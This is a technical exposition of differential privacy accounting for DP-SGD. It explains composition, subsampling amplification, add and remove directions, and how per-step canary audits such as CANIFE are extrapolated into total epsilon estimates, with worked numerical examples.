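The rules so far need little change when the steps differ in a way that the trainer fixes in advance, such as a noise multiplier that falls on a schedule. For Gaussian steps, the squares of the individual μ values add. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) established that the total privacy loss is then exactly Gaussian, and gave its mean and variance. For convolution, the accountant multiplies the transforms of the different steps. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) covers this case. If the analyst has only an (ε, δ) pair for each step, computing the optimal total for unequal pairs is #P-complete. Computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast exact solution, so analysts use approximations.

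Because squares add, the strongest steps dominate. Suppose a record's clipped gradient has length C for the first 1,000 steps of the running example and C/4 for the other 9,000. Its μ is 0.25 at each early step and 0.0625 at each later one, and the total is

√(1,000 × 0.25² + 9,000 × 0.0625²) ≈ 9.9.

The corresponding epsilon is about 90, compared with 418 from the standard analysis. The first 1,000 steps contribute almost two thirds of the sum of squares. Averaging the 10,000 μ values and multiplying by √10,000 would give a total μ of 8.1, which is too low.

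This calculation assumes that the gradient lengths are known in advance. In training, they depend on the record, the other records, and the parameters produced by earlier noisy steps. Composition theorems allow each step to depend on earlier outputs, but only if the step's guarantee holds for every possible earlier output. Clipping meets this condition because it limits every gradient's length to C, whatever the parameters are. The drawback is that the standard analysis treats every record as if its gradient had length C at every step.

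### Accounting for individual records

Typical records often have much shorter gradients than the worst case, so several groups have looked for a way to assign them a smaller privacy loss. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treated the sequence of models from a finished run as fixed. At each step they measured the length of a record's gradient on the current model, computed the Rényi loss for a gradient of that length, and added up the losses. Ordinary training computes gradients only for the records in the batch, so to save computation they recomputed the lengths only at intervals and rounded them.

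Most records had a lower epsilon than the standard bound, but records that the model fitted poorly tended to have a higher epsilon, and so weaker protection, than the others. On CIFAR-10, the average epsilon was 44.2 percent higher for the class with the lowest accuracy than for the class with the highest. On a set of face photographs, it was 35.1 percent higher for the race that the model classified least accurately than for the race it classified most accurately.

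Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, objected that such a figure is a weaker kind of guarantee, because it would hold only if the intermediate models weren't random. They proved a composition theorem that lets those models vary. For a fixed dataset and record, it bounds how well an attacker can tell training with the record from training without it. The theorem averages each step's privacy loss over the models that training tends to reach, whereas standard composition assumes the worst model that could precede each step, however unlikely.

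The average gives extra weight to models at which the record leaks a lot. A parameter p controls how much:

- As p grows, the average approaches the worst case and the gain disappears.
- When p is small, the theorem requires Rényi divergences of very high order, which are large. At p = 2 the order doubles with every step.

Thudi and colleagues show that the order at most doubles over the whole run if p is three times the number of steps.

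To apply the theorem, they trained models repeatedly and measured the gradients of randomly chosen records along the way. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used ten models and 100 records. The average record's privacy loss per step, as a fraction of the loss the standard analysis assumes, fell as training went on. Many records in MNIST and CIFAR-10 had an epsilon much lower than the standard bound, in some cases more than ten times lower, and correctly classified records had lower epsilons than misclassified ones. These figures are estimates of an upper bound and could be too low. The theorem averages an exponential, so a rare run with a high privacy loss can dominate the average, and ten runs might not include one.

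This result helps explain why attacks with ordinary images find little leakage, but it doesn't replace the proven epsilon. Its guarantee applies to one record joining one dataset, and it no longer holds if the attacker can influence the other records. The result also doesn't improve the bound for an auditor's Dirac canary, because the canary has length C at every step by design.

A third approach changes the training so that an ordinary guarantee can take advantage of short gradients. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) gives each record a budget for the sum of its squared gradient lengths. The algorithm subtracts the actual squared length at each step and stops using the record once its budget runs out. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) develops the idea for Gaussian DP. With a budget of 10,000 C², the total under the standard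 analysis in the running example, a record whose gradients always had length C/4 could take part in 160,000 steps. As Yu and colleagues point out, the budget must be a constant chosen independently of the training, so every record has the same formal guarantee. Records with short gradients contribute to more steps but don't get a smaller epsilon.

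## Subsampling: why the measured step is not the step that is counted

The total epsilon of 418 in the previous section assumes that the record is in every batch. In the real run, the record is in only about 100 of the 10,000 batches, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. Accounting for this lowers the total to about 0.94.

An auditor who measures steps that are certain to contain the canary should find a per-step epsilon of about 0.93. This does not confirm the total epsilon, because it describes a single step rather than the whole training run. The two figures agree only because of the sampling rate and the number of steps in this example.

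### The mixture

DP-SGD builds each batch by including each record independently with probability q, which is called Poisson sampling. Poisson sampling, clipping and Gaussian noise together form the subsampled Gaussian mechanism.

On the scale where the clipping limit is 1, a step without the record produces a score from N(0, σ²), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². If the record is in the dataset, the score comes from the mixture

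(1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

In the running example, the record stays out of the batch in 99 percent of steps, and the score then has the distribution N(0, σ²), as if the record didn't exist. In the other 1 percent, the centre moves to 1. The attacker has to tell this mixture from N(0, σ²). Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, prove that these two distributions are the worst case, meaning that no dataset and extra record make the attacker's task easier, for one step or for many.

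Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, express the effect of sampling as a weighted average of two trade-off curves. If f(α) is the lowest false negative rate when the record is certain to be in the batch, the lowest rate for the sampled step is

q · f(α) + (1 − q) · (1 − α).

The second term is the line for random guessing. For the step in the running example, an attacker with a false positive rate of 45 percent can reach a false negative rate of 45 percent if the record is certain to be in the batch. With sampling, the lowest false negative rate the attacker can reach is 54.9 percent, compared with 55 percent for random guessing.

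### The amplification formula

A short calculation turns the guarantee for a step that is certain to contain the record into a guarantee for the sampled step. Take any set S of outputs. Let a be the probability of S without the record, and b its probability when the record is in the batch. If the step is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then b ≤ e^ε · a + δ. When the record is in the dataset, the probability of S is

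(1 − q) · a + q · b ≤ (1 − q) · a + q · (e^ε · a + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · a + qδ.

The sampled step therefore satisfies

ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

Steinke proves that the same two numbers also cover the opposite direction, in which the outputs are more probable without the record.

In the running example, ε = 0.926 and e^ε is about 2.52. The sampled step has ε′ = log(1 + 0.01 × 1.52) ≈ 0.015, at δ′ = 0.0000001. This delta is 100 times smaller than the unsampled step's, so comparing 0.015 with 0.93 understates the benefit of sampling. At the original δ of 0.00001, the sampled step's epsilon is only about 0.008.

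When ε is small, the formula is close to ε′ = qε, which people often use instead, but at ε = 0.926 this simpler version gives 0.009 instead of 0.015. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) shows that the full formula reflects sampling itself and is not an artefact of the proof. The formula is also exact for Gaussian noise when considering outputs that are more probable with the record. At every output, the mixture's density minus e^ε′ times that of N(0, σ²) equals q times the corresponding difference for the unsampled step, with e^ε in place of e^ε′. An accountant can therefore convert the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs point by point. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) gives such a conversion for any mechanism, with a separate rule for each direction. In its tests, converting the curve was numerically more stable than converting the privacy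 loss distribution.

### The batches must stay secret

The calculation averages over whether the record was in the batch, so it holds only for an attacker who doesn't know whether it was. If the trainer publishes a log of which records were in each batch, and the record was in 100 of them, the attacker can ignore the other 9,900 steps and add up the scores of those 100. This gives the μ of 2.5 from the previous section and a total epsilon of about 13. Keeping the log secret reduces the total epsilon to 0.94.

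The output must not reveal the batch either. Steinke gives the example of a scheme that uses the whole dataset with probability q and no data otherwise. Each record is still in the batch with probability q, but there is no meaningful amplification, because the records are all included or excluded together and the other records' gradients can reveal which happened. With Poisson sampling, the rest of the batch carries no information about whether a given record is in it.

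Batch size can also leak information, since an extra record makes the batch one larger. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) proves amplification for Poisson batches when the attacker also sees a randomised count for each batch. The result also covers batches that the trainer truncates to a fixed size.

The formula also depends on how the trainer draws the batch. Some trainers draw a fixed number of records at random, so adding one record to the batch displaces another. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the sum moves by 2 instead of 1. Lebeda and colleagues prove that the trainer needs exactly twice as much noise to get the same guarantee. For a run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and 10,000 steps, they calculate a total epsilon of 0.80 with Poisson sampling and 12.98 with fixed-size batches, both at δ = 0.00001. A later section covers a third scheme, shuffled batches.

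### From one sampled step to 10,000

Basic composition over the 10,000 sampled steps gives a total epsilon of 10,000 × 0.0151 ≈ 151. The deltas add up to 0.001, which is 100 times the target.

Most of that total is an artefact of adding worst cases. Bu and colleagues derive a much smaller figure from the likelihood ratio of a single step and the central limit theorem.

1. Let r be the likelihood ratio when the record is certain to be in the batch. For a score y, r = e^((y − 1/2)/σ²).
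2. For the sampled step, the ratio is 1 + q(r − 1). Because q is small, its logarithm is close to q(r − 1).
3. Without the record, r has an average of exactly 1 and a variance of e^(1/σ²) − 1. The privacy loss of one sampled step therefore has a standard deviation of about q · √(e^(1/σ²) − 1).
4. The losses of T steps add. Their standard deviations grow by a factor of √T, and the sum approaches a Gaussian.

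A Gaussian privacy loss with standard deviation μ belongs to a mechanism with μ-Gaussian DP, so the whole run has approximately

μ = q√T · √(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

In the running example, q√T = 0.01 × 100 = 1 and √(e^(1/16) − 1) ≈ 0.254, so the total μ is about 0.254. The total epsilon is about 0.94 at δ = 0.00001. The formula is an approximation, but its error here is less than 0.01.

Abadi and colleagues reported a total of about 1.26 for the same settings, using their moments accountant. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last step of their method, which converts averages of exponentials of the privacy loss into an epsilon. For a run whose loss is exactly Gaussian with μ = 0.254, that conversion gives

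μ²/2 + μ√(2 log(1/δ)) ≈ 0.03 + 1.22 = 1.25.

Both 1.26 and 0.94 are for the same training run, with the same noise and leakage. The 0.94 figure comes from a tighter calculation.

Abadi and colleagues compared their result with an epsilon of 9.34 from the "strong composition theorem", another name for advanced composition. A standard approximation for the epsilon of a Gaussian step, amplified with the simple rule ε′ = qε and then composed, reproduces 9.34. With the exact epsilon of the Gaussian step and the full amplification formula, advanced composition gives about 14, so their comparison made the older method look better than it should have.

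| Method | Total ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition of sampled steps | 151 | 0.001 |
| Advanced composition of sampled steps | about 14 | 0.00001 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 | 0.00001 |
| Central limit formula | 0.94 | 0.00001 |

### Why 0.93 and 0.94 nearly agree

When σ is well above 1, √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) is close to 1/σ, which is the μ of a single step that is certain to contain the record. The total μ is then approximately

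q√T × (μ of one unsampled step).

In the running example, q√T is 1, so the whole run leaks about as much as one step that is certain to contain the record. The two amounts no longer match if the number of steps changes.

| Steps | q√T | ε of one step, record certain to be in the batch | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 0.93 | 2.0 |
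| 160,000 | 4 | 0.93 | 4.5 |

An audit of single steps with q_c = 1 would give the same answer for all four runs, except that more scores would make it more precise. Doubling the sampling rate has the same effect on the total as quadrupling the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.02 also has a total of about 2.0, while its per-step figure is still 0.93.

The table also shows why tighter accounting matters to people who train models. Gopi and colleagues point out that cutting epsilon from 2 to 1 can let a trainer run four times as many epochs (passes through the data) on the same privacy budget.

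### When the central limit formula understates the loss

Bu and colleagues prove their formula for a limit in which the number of steps grows while q√T approaches a constant, so each step contributes a vanishing share of the total loss. They note that σ must not be too small. In a digit-recognition experiment with σ = 1.3, the formula gave an epsilon of 0.83 and the moments accountant gave 1.19. They attributed the smaller figure to a sharper analysis. The improvement is real in the running example, but in other runs part of the reduction in epsilon can be an error.

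As noted in the previous section, the formula falls short at q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8. The table shows by how much over 10,000 steps, compared with the Poisson figures that Lebeda and colleagues computed numerically.

| δ | Total ε, numerical accountant | Total ε, central limit formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.000001 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.0000001 | 1.19 | 0.90 |

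The formula is too low by about 9 percent at the largest δ and by about 24 percent at the smallest. With so little noise, a single step can reveal a lot. If the record is in the batch and the noise is three standard deviations above its average, that one step adds about 0.09 to the privacy loss, almost half the whole run's standard deviation of 0.19. Such steps are rare, but they make the upper tail of the total heavier than a Gaussian tail, and a smaller δ depends on outcomes further out in that tail. In the running example, the same event adds only 0.012, about a twentieth of the run's standard deviation.

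A trainer who wants a guarantee should use a numerical accountant, but the formula is still useful for checking the accountant's output and seeing how the total depends on q, T and σ.

### Adding a record and removing one

If a step is certain to include the record, the two hypotheses are symmetric because they are Gaussians of the same width. Sampling breaks this symmetry. The likelihood ratio of a sampled step is 1 + q(r − 1), where r can be arbitrarily large but never negative. A high score can therefore raise the odds that the record was in the dataset by any factor, but a low score can reduce them only to 1 − q times their previous value, a 1 percent drop in the running example, because the record was probably not in the batch anyway.

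The literature names the two directions after the change to the dataset. The "remove" direction concerns outputs that are more probable with the record, and the "add" direction concerns outputs that are more probable without it. For one sampled step of the running example:

- In the remove direction, epsilon is 0.015 at δ = 0.0000001, and no finite epsilon is enough at δ = 0.
- In the add direction, epsilon is never more than −log(0.99) ≈ 0.010, even at δ = 0.

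*Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) likewise concludes that Poisson sampling improves the trade-off curve but leaves it asymmetric. The directions are easy to mix up, and *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) notes that a lemma it takes from earlier work has them the wrong way round, apparently because of a typo.

For a single step and any epsilon of zero or more, the remove direction is always worse. Lebeda and colleagues show that this can fail after composition, so an accountant cannot simply ignore the add direction. Their example is a mechanism that reports whether the record is in the batch and is right three times out of four, with q = 1/2. With the record in the dataset, the two answers are equally likely. Without it, the mechanism answers "absent" three quarters of the time. After two steps, the required δ depends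 on the direction as follows.

| ε | δ, remove direction | δ, add direction |
|---|---|---|
| log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 | 0.167 | 0.229 |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The add direction is worse at the smaller epsilon, and the remove direction is worse at the larger one. An accountant that composed only the remove direction would report too small a δ at ε = 0.29. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) fixes this by composing each direction separately over all the steps and taking the larger δ at each epsilon. According to that paper, earlier work that composed only the remove direction proved a guarantee only for removing a record. Google's differential privacy library computes both directions.

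Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem and that the remove direction is always the worse one for DP-SGD. They searched a wide range of settings and found no counterexample, but they have no proof. Which direction is worse hardly matters in the running example, because over 10,000 steps both come close to the same Gaussian curve with μ = 0.254.

### Why sampled steps are hard to audit

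An auditor could avoid the mismatch between the measured step and the counted step by setting the canary's sampling rate q_c to the real q. In the running example, the canary would then enter about 100 of the 10,000 batches, so about 9,900 of the scores in the "with the canary" group would be pure noise.

With the threshold halfway between 0 and 1, the canary would change the share of scores above the threshold by 0.1 percentage points with sampling and 10 percentage points without it. The number of scores needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size. About 200 scores per group are enough for the unsampled difference to reach two standard errors. The sampled difference needs about two million, so showing that a sampled step leaks anything would take 200 full training runs.

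Subsampling also makes the canary hard to detect in the tail, where the epsilon becomes visible. A canary that is certain to be in the batch more than doubles the rate of scores above the threshold of 15.3, but with sampling it raises the rate only from 6.54 to 6.65 per 100,000.

The auditor also can no longer use μ as a shortcut, because the scores with the canary are no longer Gaussian. Exact error rates now give a μ of 0.0025 at the midpoint threshold and 0.0041 at a threshold of 15.3, so no single μ describes the step. An estimator that doesn't assume a shape for the score distribution, such as that of Askin and colleagues, avoids this error but still needs enough scores.

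Nasr and colleagues encountered the problem when they audited a sampled Gaussian step at a much higher sampling rate, q_c = 1/4, with σ² = 0.3 and 10,000 observations. They compared the measured error rates with two predicted curves, one from a PLD accountant and one from Gaussian DP with the same epsilon at δ = 0.00001. The attack did worse than both curves predicted, particularly at higher false positive rates.

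The mixture explains much of the gap. At a false positive rate of 50 percent, the Gaussian curve with the same epsilon predicts a false negative rate of about 7 percent. The best possible attack on the mixture can only lower that rate to 38 percent, because three quarters of the steps have no canary. The two curves agree in the extreme tail, where the choice of δ makes them match, and are far apart elsewhere.

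The asymmetry between the directions can explain some of the gap with the PLD curve. An (ε, δ) guarantee covers both adding and removing a record, so a trade-off curve reconstructed from such guarantees must lie below the curves of both directions. With these settings, the reconstructed curve would allow a false negative rate of 34 percent at the same point, while the best possible attack achieves 38 percent. An auditor could therefore find that the best possible attack falls short of the predicted curve even if the code and the accounting are both correct.

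Nasr and colleagues concluded that a tight audit of a sampled step may need optimal thresholds and attacks with more precise false positive rates. They also kept the sampling when they audited finished models, and the measured epsilon was far below the proven one. For a proven epsilon of 8, the highest lower bound on CIFAR-10 was about 1.6. They could not easily separate the effect of sampling on the estimate from the effect of hiding the intermediate steps.

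## Converting a per-step estimate into a total, premise by premise

An auditor who can't collect millions of scores from a sampled step can still estimate the total epsilon. They measure the step with the canary certain to be in the batch, which takes only a few thousand scores, then use a privacy accountant to add the effects of sampling and composition. This total is an extrapolation, based partly on measurement and partly on assumptions the auditor enters into the accountant.

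In the running example, the calculation goes like this.

1. Measure μ for a step that is certain to contain the canary. The exact value is 0.25.
2. Turn μ into a noise multiplier, σ = 1/μ = 4.
3. Give the accountant this σ, along with q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. It returns a total epsilon of 0.94.

A real audit yields a lower bound on μ, not its exact value. With 10,000 scores per group, the typical bound of 0.20 gives σ = 5 and a total of about 0.74. With 1,000 scores per group, the typical bound of 0.09 gives σ ≈ 11 and a total of about 0.3. In each case the measurement determines only σ, and the auditor must supply q. If the auditor entered q = 1 instead of 0.01, the exact measurement would give a total of 418.

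### CANIFE: from one round to a training run

*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) applies the conversion to federated learning, in which many people's devices train a shared model without sending their data to a server. In each round, a sample of devices computes updates from their own data, and the server receives only the sum of the clipped updates with Gaussian noise added. A round therefore corresponds to a step of DP-SGD, and a "record" is all of one user's data.

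The attacker is a rogue user who can choose their data but can't send an arbitrary update. They start from random pixels or characters and optimise them into a canary whose gradient has a length of about C and is nearly at right angles to the updates of simulated users. For a model trained on Shakespeare, one canary was mostly commas.

1. Freeze the model and design a canary for it.
2. Run 100 mock rounds with different users each time. Include the canary with probability 1/2 and record the dot product of the noisy sum with the canary's update.
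3. Compute the direct formula for epsilon at every threshold and keep the largest result as the round's estimate.
4. Find the noise multiplier at which a single Gaussian step would have this epsilon.
5. Use that noise multiplier for every round until the next audit, which on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, came 40 rounds later.
6. Give the whole sequence of noise multipliers to a Rényi accountant with the real sampling rate q.

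Maddock and colleagues trained models with a proven total epsilon of 50 on CelebA, a collection of tweets, and Shakespeare's text. On all three datasets, the per-round estimate was 4 to 5 times lower than the proven per-round epsilon. The extrapolated total on CelebA was about 6, more than 8 times lower than the proven total.

### A fitted curve for ordinary training

Nasr and colleagues published a similar conversion for DP-SGD in 2023. They lower-bound the epsilon of one step, convert it to the corresponding Gaussian noise level, and compose over all the steps. They do this because Gaussian composition is exact, so a tight bound on each step gives a tight bound on the run. A step on a randomly sampled batch isn't a Gaussian mechanism, so Nasr and colleagues compose those steps with a privacy loss distribution.

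They tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096, using Dirac gradients as canaries. The table shows their lower bounds, calculated in three ways.

| Proven total ε | Fitted curve, Clopper–Pearson limits | Fitted curve, Bayesian interval | Direct formula, Clopper–Pearson limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 | 1.37 |
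| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 13.95 | 5.25 |

At a proven epsilon of 8, replacing the direct formula with the fitted curve raised the bound from 3.63 to 5.80, and also using the less strict interval raised it to 7.09. The 2026 recalculation by Dorseuil and colleagues showed that these figures are all somewhat too high because they use the best threshold for the scores at hand.

The bounds hardly depended on the data. For a dataset of random pixels with random labels, the two fitted figures at a proven epsilon of 8 were 7.14 and 7.12. This is expected when the auditor supplies the canary's gradient and the trainer supplies the noise. These totals describe the training mechanism, so a model that had learned nothing would give much the same result.

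### Does the step have the assumed curve?

The section on single steps described a mechanism that answers only "present" or "absent" and is wrong 45 percent of the time. Its epsilon is 0.20, but an auditor who fits a Gaussian to its error rates gets 0.93. Composition over 10,000 steps makes this overestimate smaller relative to the true epsilon.

For many weak sampled steps, the total depends on the variance of the likelihood ratio r, which for a Gaussian step is e^(1/σ²) − 1. In the running example this is 0.0645. For the answering mechanism it is

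0.55²/0.45 + 0.45²/0.55 − 1 ≈ 0.0404.

With the same q and number of steps, the total μ is 0.254 for the Gaussian step and 0.201 for the answering mechanism, so the total epsilon is 0.94 for the first and 0.73 for the second. An error that multiplied the step's epsilon by more than 4 multiplies the total epsilon by about 1.3. The rare outputs that determine a step's epsilon at a small δ have much less effect on the total over thousands of steps.

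The same fact causes an error when an auditor infers the noise level from the step's epsilon. Suppose the step is Gaussian and the auditor applies the direct formula with the threshold halfway between the two bell curves, which gives 0.20. A Gaussian step has ε = 0.20 at a noise multiplier of about 16, and with that multiplier the accountant returns a total of about 0.20 instead of 0.94. The error comes from using a formula that makes no assumption about the curve, then treating its result as if it described a Gaussian.

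CANIFE combines the two formulas this way in its third and fourth steps. Searching all thresholds recovers some of the loss, but 100 scores seldom reach the tail where the direct formula is accurate. Estimating μ from the error rates and composing it avoids this problem when the scores are close to Gaussian.

Sampling adds a complication because the accountant must compose a mixture. Nasr and colleagues remark in a footnote that approximating the sampled step by Gaussian DP would also be acceptable because the approximation is conservative in practice. Gopi and colleagues likewise found that the same approximation can significantly underreport the true epsilon, which invalidates a proven upper bound but is harmless in a lower bound. However, the approximation is not guaranteed to underreport epsilon. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* notes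 that the resulting figures are approximations, not strict bounds, and are expected to be inaccurate when there are few steps.

### Do the audited steps stand for the rest?

With a Dirac gradient, any step can represent the others, but with canary images, Nasr and colleagues got a larger lower bound from the early steps than from the whole run. In their main image experiment, which used canaries designed for the current model, they therefore collected scores only from the first 250 of the 2,500 steps. The bounds for their larger network came close to the proven values for epsilons below 10.

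Composing an estimate from the first 250 steps over 2,500 steps assumes that the later steps leak as much, but their own comparison suggests they don't. For the earlier record whose clipped gradient shrinks from C to C/4 after the first 1,000 steps of the running example, the central limit formula with sampling gives the following totals, which show how much this can matter.

| Scores used | Estimated μ of a step | Extrapolated total ε |
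|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 steps only | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| All 10,000 steps pooled | about 0.08 | about 0.27 |
| Each step with its own μ | 0.25, then 0.0625 | about 0.34 |

The last row gives the correct total. Extrapolating from the early steps gives nearly three times as much. Pooling all the scores underestimates the total because it averages the μ values instead of their squares.

Nasr and colleagues don't know why the later steps leaked less. They mention theoretical work showing that leakage levels off as training converges in convex models, but no such theorem covers deep networks. The effect disappeared on the dataset of random pixels.

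Early steps do not always leak the most. When Maddock and colleagues trained on tweets, the estimate for a round started small, rose during the first pass through the data, and then stayed almost constant. The attack itself may partly explain this. Designing a canary worked less reliably in the first 1,000 rounds, and in runs without noise the attack became more accurate as the model did. A low estimate early in training could therefore mean either that the model leaks little or that the canary is poor.

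The remedy is to audit throughout the run and compose each estimate over the rounds it covers, as CANIFE does. On CelebA, CANIFE ran 64 audits over about 2,550 rounds, so each estimate covered about 40 rounds. Holding an estimate constant for that long is a mild assumption when neighbouring estimates agree. Applying one checkpoint's estimate to the whole run requires a much stronger assumption.

### Could one record be the canary every time?

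The record that differential privacy protects stays the same throughout training, but CANIFE designs a new canary for the current model at each audited round. The composed total therefore combines the worst record for round 40 with the worst record for round 80, and so on, though there may be no one whose data is the worst in every round.

To see how large the error can be, suppose that in the running example each of ten records has a gradient of length C during a different tenth of the run and no gradient otherwise. An auditor who always tests the record that currently has a gradient finds μ = 0.25 throughout the run and extrapolates to a total epsilon of 0.94. Each record's actual total μ is smaller than the extrapolated one by a factor of √10, so its total epsilon is about 0.27.

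Whether the practice is justified depends on which attacker the auditor assumes. The proofs behind DP-SGD allow an attacker to choose a new worst case at each step after seeing the earlier outputs. A rogue user in federated learning could do something close to this by replacing the data on their device before every round. Using a fresh canary at each step is a fair test of privacy against such an attacker, and so is using Dirac gradients, since the proofs let the attacker insert them.

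For an ordinary user whose photographs don't change, the actual privacy loss may be less than the accountant's total even when every step's bound is tight. Bu and colleagues explain that the composed trade-off curve can't be improved in general because some sequence of mechanisms attains it, but other sequences may not. *A Randomized Approach for Tight Privacy Accounting* (2023) similarly notes that accounting software computes δ for a pair of distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the mechanism's outputs, then treats the result as the mechanism's own δ.

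Modi and colleagues conclude from this that proven totals, which allow for inserted gradients, may overestimate the leakage when nobody can insert one, and that a trainer can often prevent insertion by computing all the gradients in-house and publishing no checkpoints. An extrapolated total based on Dirac gradients may also overestimate the leakage, because it assumes an attacker with powers that the trainer may have removed.

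### Independent noise and random batches

Two further premises concern the relation between steps, and scores from separate steps can't confirm either of them.

The accountant's calculation assumes that each step draws new noise. Suppose a bug makes the trainer use every noise vector twice, in consecutive steps. The noise in each score still has standard deviation σ, so the audit finds the same per-step epsilon of 0.93. But an attacker who knows the other records' gradients can subtract one noisy sum from the next, which cancels the noise and reveals with certainty whether the canary was in exactly one of the two batches.

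An auditor can check whether noise repeats from one step to the next by reading the same entry of the noisy gradient sum at every step and correlating consecutive scores. With 10,000 scores and independent noise, the correlation should lie within about 0.02 of zero. The Dirac canary that worked best for Nasr and colleagues moved to a new random entry at each step, so an auditor using it that way would miss the repeated noise.

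Some private training methods correlate the noise across steps so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise, which makes the final model more accurate. The conversion doesn't apply to these methods. Agrawal and colleagues audited two of them, DP-FTRL and a variant of it, by scoring the whole run instead.

The accountant also assumes Poisson sampling. In the running example, this premise accounts for the whole difference between 418 and 0.94, and an audit with q_c = 1 provides no evidence for it. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) object to CANIFE on this ground in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, arguing that real federated systems can't sample users independently in each round because devices take part when they are available. For such a system, CANIFE's total is based on a sampling scheme that wasn't used in training.

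### Does a lower bound survive the accountant?

More noise always means a smaller total epsilon, so an auditor who underestimates a step's leakage overestimates the noise level σ and gets a total that is too low. If every other premise holds and the accountant is exact, a lower bound on the step's leakage gives a lower bound on the run's total epsilon.

However, the accountant is often not exact. CANIFE uses a Rényi accountant, which returns an upper bound on the epsilon for a given σ. In the running example, an auditor who measured σ = 4 perfectly would get just over 1.0 from such an accountant with the conversion that Maddock and colleagues use. The true total is 0.94, so this "empirical" figure would be higher than any attack could achieve. The accountant of Gopi and colleagues returns both lower and upper bounds, and the lower bound is the right choice for an audit.

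Confidence in the per-step estimates doesn't automatically carry over to the total either. Nasr and colleagues pool their scores into a single estimate, so one 95 percent confidence statement covers it. CANIFE composes 64 separate estimates on CelebA. Maddock and colleagues report confidence intervals for individual rounds, but they build the total from the point estimates, each taken at the threshold that gave the largest result. For the total to hold with 95 percent confidence, all 64 bounds would have to hold together, which allows each an error probability of about 0.08 percent. With 50 mock rounds on each side, even an attack that made no mistakes could then certify an epsilon of only about 1.8 per round.

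The point estimates also have a ceiling, which Maddock and colleagues put at 3.89 per round for 100 mock rounds. This is roughly what the direct formula gives for one mistake in 50. An attack with no mistakes gives infinity instead, which they saw once, in a model trained without noise. At the δ of 0.01 that they use for a round, an epsilon of 3.89 corresponds to a noise multiplier of about 0.68, so a model trained with less noise will appear to have a multiplier of at least 0.68. One of their CIFAR-10 models, with a proven total epsilon of 25, had a noise multiplier of 0.423.

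Because the estimate for each round is capped, the estimate for the total is capped too. For CelebA, with 100 of 8,408 users in each of about 2,550 rounds, a noise multiplier of 0.68 gives a total epsilon of roughly 10 at δ = 0.00001. If every round reached the cap, the audit would therefore give about 10 for a model with a proven epsilon of 50. The reported estimate was 6, and better canaries could have raised it only to about 10, so most of the gap between 6 and 50 would have remained.

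The cap and the direct formula bias CANIFE's total downward, while the choice of the best threshold, the Rényi accountant and the fresh canary at each round bias it upward. The total alone doesn't show which errors are larger, so it is an estimate and not a lower bound. Maddock and colleagues call it a measure of empirical privacy and don't claim it is a bound.

### A test against a direct lower bound

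Andrew and colleagues tested the conversion in a setting chosen to satisfy its assumptions. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, for one pass through the data with a batch size of 128 and a noise multiplier of 0.2. The proven total epsilon was 34.5. They followed the CANIFE procedure, with 100 scores at every hundredth round, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

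They also needed another estimate for comparison. Nobody knows the true epsilon of such a run, because finding it would require a provably optimal attack. They therefore planted 1,000 random gradients as canaries, attacked the whole run, and calculated a lower bound on epsilon from the attack's error rates, with no composition step. Their own estimator, which fits Gaussians to the same kind of score, gave another figure.

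| Method | Total ε (average of 50 runs) |
|---|---|
| CANIFE, extrapolated from audited rounds | 0.88 |
| Direct lower bound from the whole run | 1.82 |
| Estimate by Andrew and colleagues | 6.8 |
| Proven upper bound | 34.5 |

CANIFE's total is too low as an estimate of the run's epsilon, because an attack had already demonstrated about twice as much leakage. Their own figure of 6.8 at least lies between the lower bound of 1.82 and the upper bound of 34.5, but that range is too wide to rule out much, and they concede that 6.8 could be an overestimate.

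Andrew and colleagues blame the conversion's use of a lower bound for each round, the cap from the small number of scores, and the canary. At these settings, even if every round reached 3.89, the total would be only a little over 2, so the cap alone would have kept CANIFE from reporting 6.8 with any canary. They also argue that their random canaries are stronger. CANIFE makes its canary nearly orthogonal to a held-out set of updates, which may differ from those in the audited batch, while a random gradient in a model with many parameters is nearly orthogonal to any update.

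CANIFE's total of 0.88 and the direct bound of 1.82 assume attackers with different powers, so the gap between them is weaker evidence against CANIFE than it would otherwise be. CANIFE's attacker can only choose data, while the direct bound comes from inserted gradients. A total of 0.88 could be roughly right for an attacker who can only supply an image, even though 1.82 is a valid lower bound for one who can supply a gradient. The comparison does show that CANIFE's total shouldn't be quoted as the epsilon of the training run, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from the extrapolation and how much from the weaker canary.

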